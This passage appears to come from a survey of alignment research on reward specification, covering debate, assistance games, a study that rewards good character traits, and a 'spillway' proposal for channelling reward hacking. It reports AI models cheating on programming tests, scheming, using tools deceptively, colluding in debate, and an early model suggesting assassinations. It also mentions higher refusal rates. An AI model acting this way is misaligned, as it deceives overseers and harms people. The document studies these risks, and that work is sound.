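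Arb Research's list for 2025 includes a new protocol called prover-estimator debate and a sketch of how debate could support a formal argument that a system is safe. Debate's basic weakness is that some arguments are wrong but no one can locate the faulty step. A persuasive debater can also convince a judge with a false argument, and two debaters can collude.

Getting the truth from the system itself would be simpler. Dragan no longer worries much that a robot won't realise people value a house of cards, because language models have learned such things. Turning that knowledge into the training target is harder. In 2024 Dragan showed that asking a model directly was unreliable. Asked whether to make people merely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly, the model answered no when it had to explain its answer and yes when it only had to give a yes or no.

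Researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge try to extract a model's knowledge from its internal activity. If they succeed, a reward could reflect all of the model's knowledge about its own work. The known limit, which Friedl and colleagues described, is that it is ambiguous whether a model reports the truth or what people would believe.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

In an assistance game, the AI's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what the person says and does. The approach is meant to stop the AI from treating a flawed reward as definitive.

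Suppose an action is worth 10 to the person with probability $p$, and otherwise costs them 20. If the AI acts without asking, the expected value is

$$10p-20(1-p).$$

Suppose an AI is considering an action that has probability $p$ of being good, and that a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −20. If the AI asks first and the person vetoes a bad action, the expected value is $10p$. At $p=0.8$, acting without asking is worth 4 and asking is worth 8, so the AI should ask. At $p=0.99$, acting is worth 9.7 and asking 9.9, so if answering takes time and trouble worth 0.5 to the person, the AI should act without asking.

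That is sensible if the AI's estimate is right. If it has misunderstood how people express their preferences, it can become confident in the wrong answer and stop asking. More evidence may not help, because the AI misreads it in the same way. Training also has to produce a system that really has this uncertain goal. Arb Research lists AssistanceZero, a 2025 method for solving assistance games at larger scale, and a study of assistants that interfere with what people can observe.

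### Rewarding good character

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether rewarding good behaviour in one set of situations improves behaviour in others. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, which here means accepting correction and shutdown. A language model wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a manager wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes. An answer scores higher if it avoids a risky update of the whole fleet and admits the remaining danger.

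They trained two models with the same amount of computing power. The first got the usual reinforcement learning data, and for the second they replaced 5% of that data with these conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

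In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the ordinary one on 17 of 19 tests. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although the added conversations contained nothing about programming.

The researchers also reran the original 5% of conversations with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions instead. The resulting model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the one rewarded for the traits improved on seven. This comes close to the counterfactual test, because only the reward changed.

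Some of the improvement came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversation. On questions that neither model refused, scores still rose on 19 of 20 tests, though seven of those measured the trained traits. Scores barely changed on two of the tests most relevant to catastrophe, going from 0.549 to 0.551 for avoiding scheming and from 0.613 to 0.610 for avoiding deception in written reasoning. In a separate, more favourable analysis, misaligned behaviour on the scheming test fell from 68.0% to 39.4%. Deceptive use of tools also fell, from 91.3% to 67.8%, but still occurred most of the time.

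The good behaviour was also harder to undo. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the average score on five health tests fell by 0.251 for the ordinary model and by 0.119 for the other model. Training the other model to give bad medical advice also did less damage to its behaviour elsewhere, but that comparison was with a model that had no reinforcement learning, so any long reinforcement learning run might have had the same effect.

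### Did the model learn better goals?

The study gives some support to the idea that better rewards improve learned goals. The model cheated less at programming, so something more general changed than its habits in medical conversations. The control with a different reward suggests that the reward caused this change. Good behaviour spread in this study, whereas in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, cheating at programming sometimes spread to unrelated behaviour.

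But the model's scores would rise whether it had become more honest or had learned that graders like honest-looking answers. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help distinguish these two explanations. If a copy of the model were trained to believe that its grader rewards finishing the task by any means, and it stayed honest, that would be much better evidence of an improved goal. Jagadeesh and colleagues report no such test.

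The researchers checked whether the model was behaving well only because it recognised artificial tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests drew on real usage data from OpenAI's products, and the model improved on 14 of them. The average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, well below the 9.1 for all the tests.

The results are encouraging about ordinary goal misgeneralisation because they suggest that correct feedback in one area can improve behaviour in areas that training never covered. They are much weaker evidence about deceptive alignment, since a deceptive model could also do well on these tests.

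### Living with flawed rewards

Other researchers assume that some rewards will stay flawed and try to control what models learn from them. In inoculation prompting, for example, they ask the model for the bad behaviour during training. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes directing reward hacking into a harmless wish to score well, much as a dam's spillway carries off floodwater that would otherwise wear the dam away.

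Before reinforcement learning starts, developers would teach the model to want a high score on its current task, judged by whatever criteria the user describes. They could do this with invented documents or a passage in the model's specification. If the model later finds a way to cheat, training should strengthen this wish instead of a more dangerous motive, such as a long-term desire for power.

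When developers deploy the model, they tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. A model that believes them has nothing to gain by cheating and can act on its other motives. Redwood Research compares this to hunger, which stops driving behaviour after a meal. This works only if the model is easy to satisfy and trusts what developers tell it about its score.

Inoculation works through the prompt, which a model may learn to ignore if cheating is always rewarded. The spillway is supposed to change how the model interprets cheating before training begins. Developers could use both methods, and neither requires them to find every loophole in the reward.

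The plan to satisfy a model's desire to score well could fail in several ways. That desire might crowd out the model's good motives, leaving little to guide it once the desire is satisfied. Some cheating, such as ending a program early with a success code, may also be a reflex that a promised score wouldn't stop. The model might even try less hard once it had nothing left to earn. The wrong person could also exploit the model's trust, for example by stealing the model and announcing new scoring criteria. Redwood Research was still running its first experiments when it published the proposal, so the case for it is theoretical.

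### The case for working on specification

Better specification can reduce several risks at once. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* argues that a system aligned with its developer is less likely to pursue goals that nobody wants and more likely to refuse a user who wants help with a weapon. But much depends on whom the system is aligned with. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only later to be harmless. When a tester of the early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

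Shah and colleagues' plan excludes structural risks because each may need its own solution, and many need new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. But they argue that if developers can align a model to any target, regulators can require targets that are hard to define exactly, such as not manipulating customers. Without alignment techniques, regulators would have to settle for rules that software can check mechanically, which companies could satisfy without achieving the rules' purpose.

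This is a good argument where a capable regulator exists. In the Production Web, rewards that were correct for humanity helped only while owners couldn't replace them. Better specification would make such rewards possible, but enforcement would have to stop owners from replacing them. Enforcement would do little about a company that moved abroad or a thief who retrained a stolen model.

### Why alignment may not be enough

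Critics object that the future could still go badly even if researchers solved every technical alignment problem. Companies could still race each other, and leaders could use faithful AI to seize power. Governments that draw their income from machines would also have less reason to look after their citizens, as has happened in some countries that live off natural resources. Even if such a government paid its own people a basic income, people in other countries might get nothing.

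If misalignment would obviously kill everyone, it is persuasive to reply, as many do, that any organisation able to align its AI would do so to keep its owners alive. That reply doesn't address the worry about power. The critics' objection is much weaker if "aligned" means serving all of humanity, but then solving alignment includes getting the owners to accept that target.

Partial success can also make things worse. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* calls this the "dangerous valley" problem: a system becomes safe enough for its developer to launch but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a launch is worth 10 to the developer, and an accident would cost the developer 50 and society as a whole 1,000. At a 30% risk of an accident, the developer expects to lose 5 and holds back. If better alignment cuts the risk to 5%, the developer expects to gain 7.5 and launches, while society expects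 to lose 40. The launch benefits society only if the risk is below 1%. Further alignment work could lower the risk that far, and a regulator with the necessary power could block the launch until then.

### Where the effort goes

Arb Research estimated how many full-time staff worked on various approaches in 2025.

| Approach | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the outputs of existing models | More than 500 |
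| Reverse engineering networks | 100–200 |
| Filters and monitors for models in use | More than 100 |
| AI-generated training data for alignment | 50–150 |
| Safer reinforcement learning, including reward learning | 20–70 |
| Better human preference data | 20–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 |
| Getting safe work from AI that may be misaligned | 5–50 |

These figures are rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and the categories overlap. The first row covers the teams at most AI companies that turn a raw model into a product, so much of that work would happen even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Arb Research also lists what has to be true for this approach to be enough, including that training produces no learned optimisers with goals of their own and that models are bad at deceiving people on the first try.

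*Safeguarding the Safeguards* argues that governments and charities should favour work that reduces large risks without adding much usefulness, because companies already pay for alignment work that makes their products more useful. By that standard, another improvement in learning from ratings is a weaker candidate for public money than a method for reading the information stored in a model.

The review leaves out most work on misuse and policy, so it can't show how much effort goes into structural risks. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts events in the field's history and finds that foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. This shows a change of emphasis, but the percentages don't measure spending, because one event can represent a single essay or the work of a large team.

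### Coverage by pathway

The table treats humanity as the principal and assumes that each programme works roughly as its supporters hope. "Partly" means partly prevented and "not" means not prevented. Most of the programmes aim to make training feedback correct. Online learning is also meant to keep the reward correct in situations that first come up during use. The spillway does not change the reward.

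| Programme | Bad reward | Badly learned goal | Misuse | Interaction of AI systems | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Partly: raters can be fooled | Not: many goals fit the same ratings | Partly: raters can favour refusals | Not: raters usually judge one system's answers | Not: each owner chooses the raters |
| Online learning | Partly: works while people can still correct it | Partly: new cases can correct the goal | Partly: closes known jailbreaks | Partly: people can penalise collusion they notice | Not: rivals can save money by correcting less |
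| Constitutions | Partly: the text leaves gaps | Partly: reasons can carry over to new cases | Partly: a thief can train the rules away | Partly: systems can share rules | Partly: regulators can enforce a text |
| Step scoring | Partly: penalises cheating that gets results | Not: good steps can hide a bad goal | Partly: can catch a harmful step | Not: checks one system at a time | Not: rewarding results may pay better |
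| Debate and amplification | Partly: finds errors that people miss | Not: a deceiver can argue honestly until it matters | Partly: can expose a disguised request | Not: debaters can collude | Partly: owners get better warnings |
| Eliciting knowledge | Partly: reveals faked results | Partly: could expose a hidden goal | Partly: could expose a secret loyalty | Partly: could expose collusion | Not: owners may know the danger and race anyway |
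| Assistance games | Partly: the AI asks when unsure | Partly: helps if training instils the uncertain goal | Not: the AI may be assisting the attacker | Not: each AI assists its own user | Not: users' interests still conflict |
| Rewarding good traits | Partly: reduced some cheating | Partly: good behaviour spread to new tasks | Partly: resisted some harmful prompts | Partly: training included negotiation | Not: owners can reward other traits |
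| Spillway | Partly: makes loopholes less harmful | Partly: steers learning towards a safer motive | Not: a thief can set new criteria | Not: concerns one system's motives | Not: competition continues |
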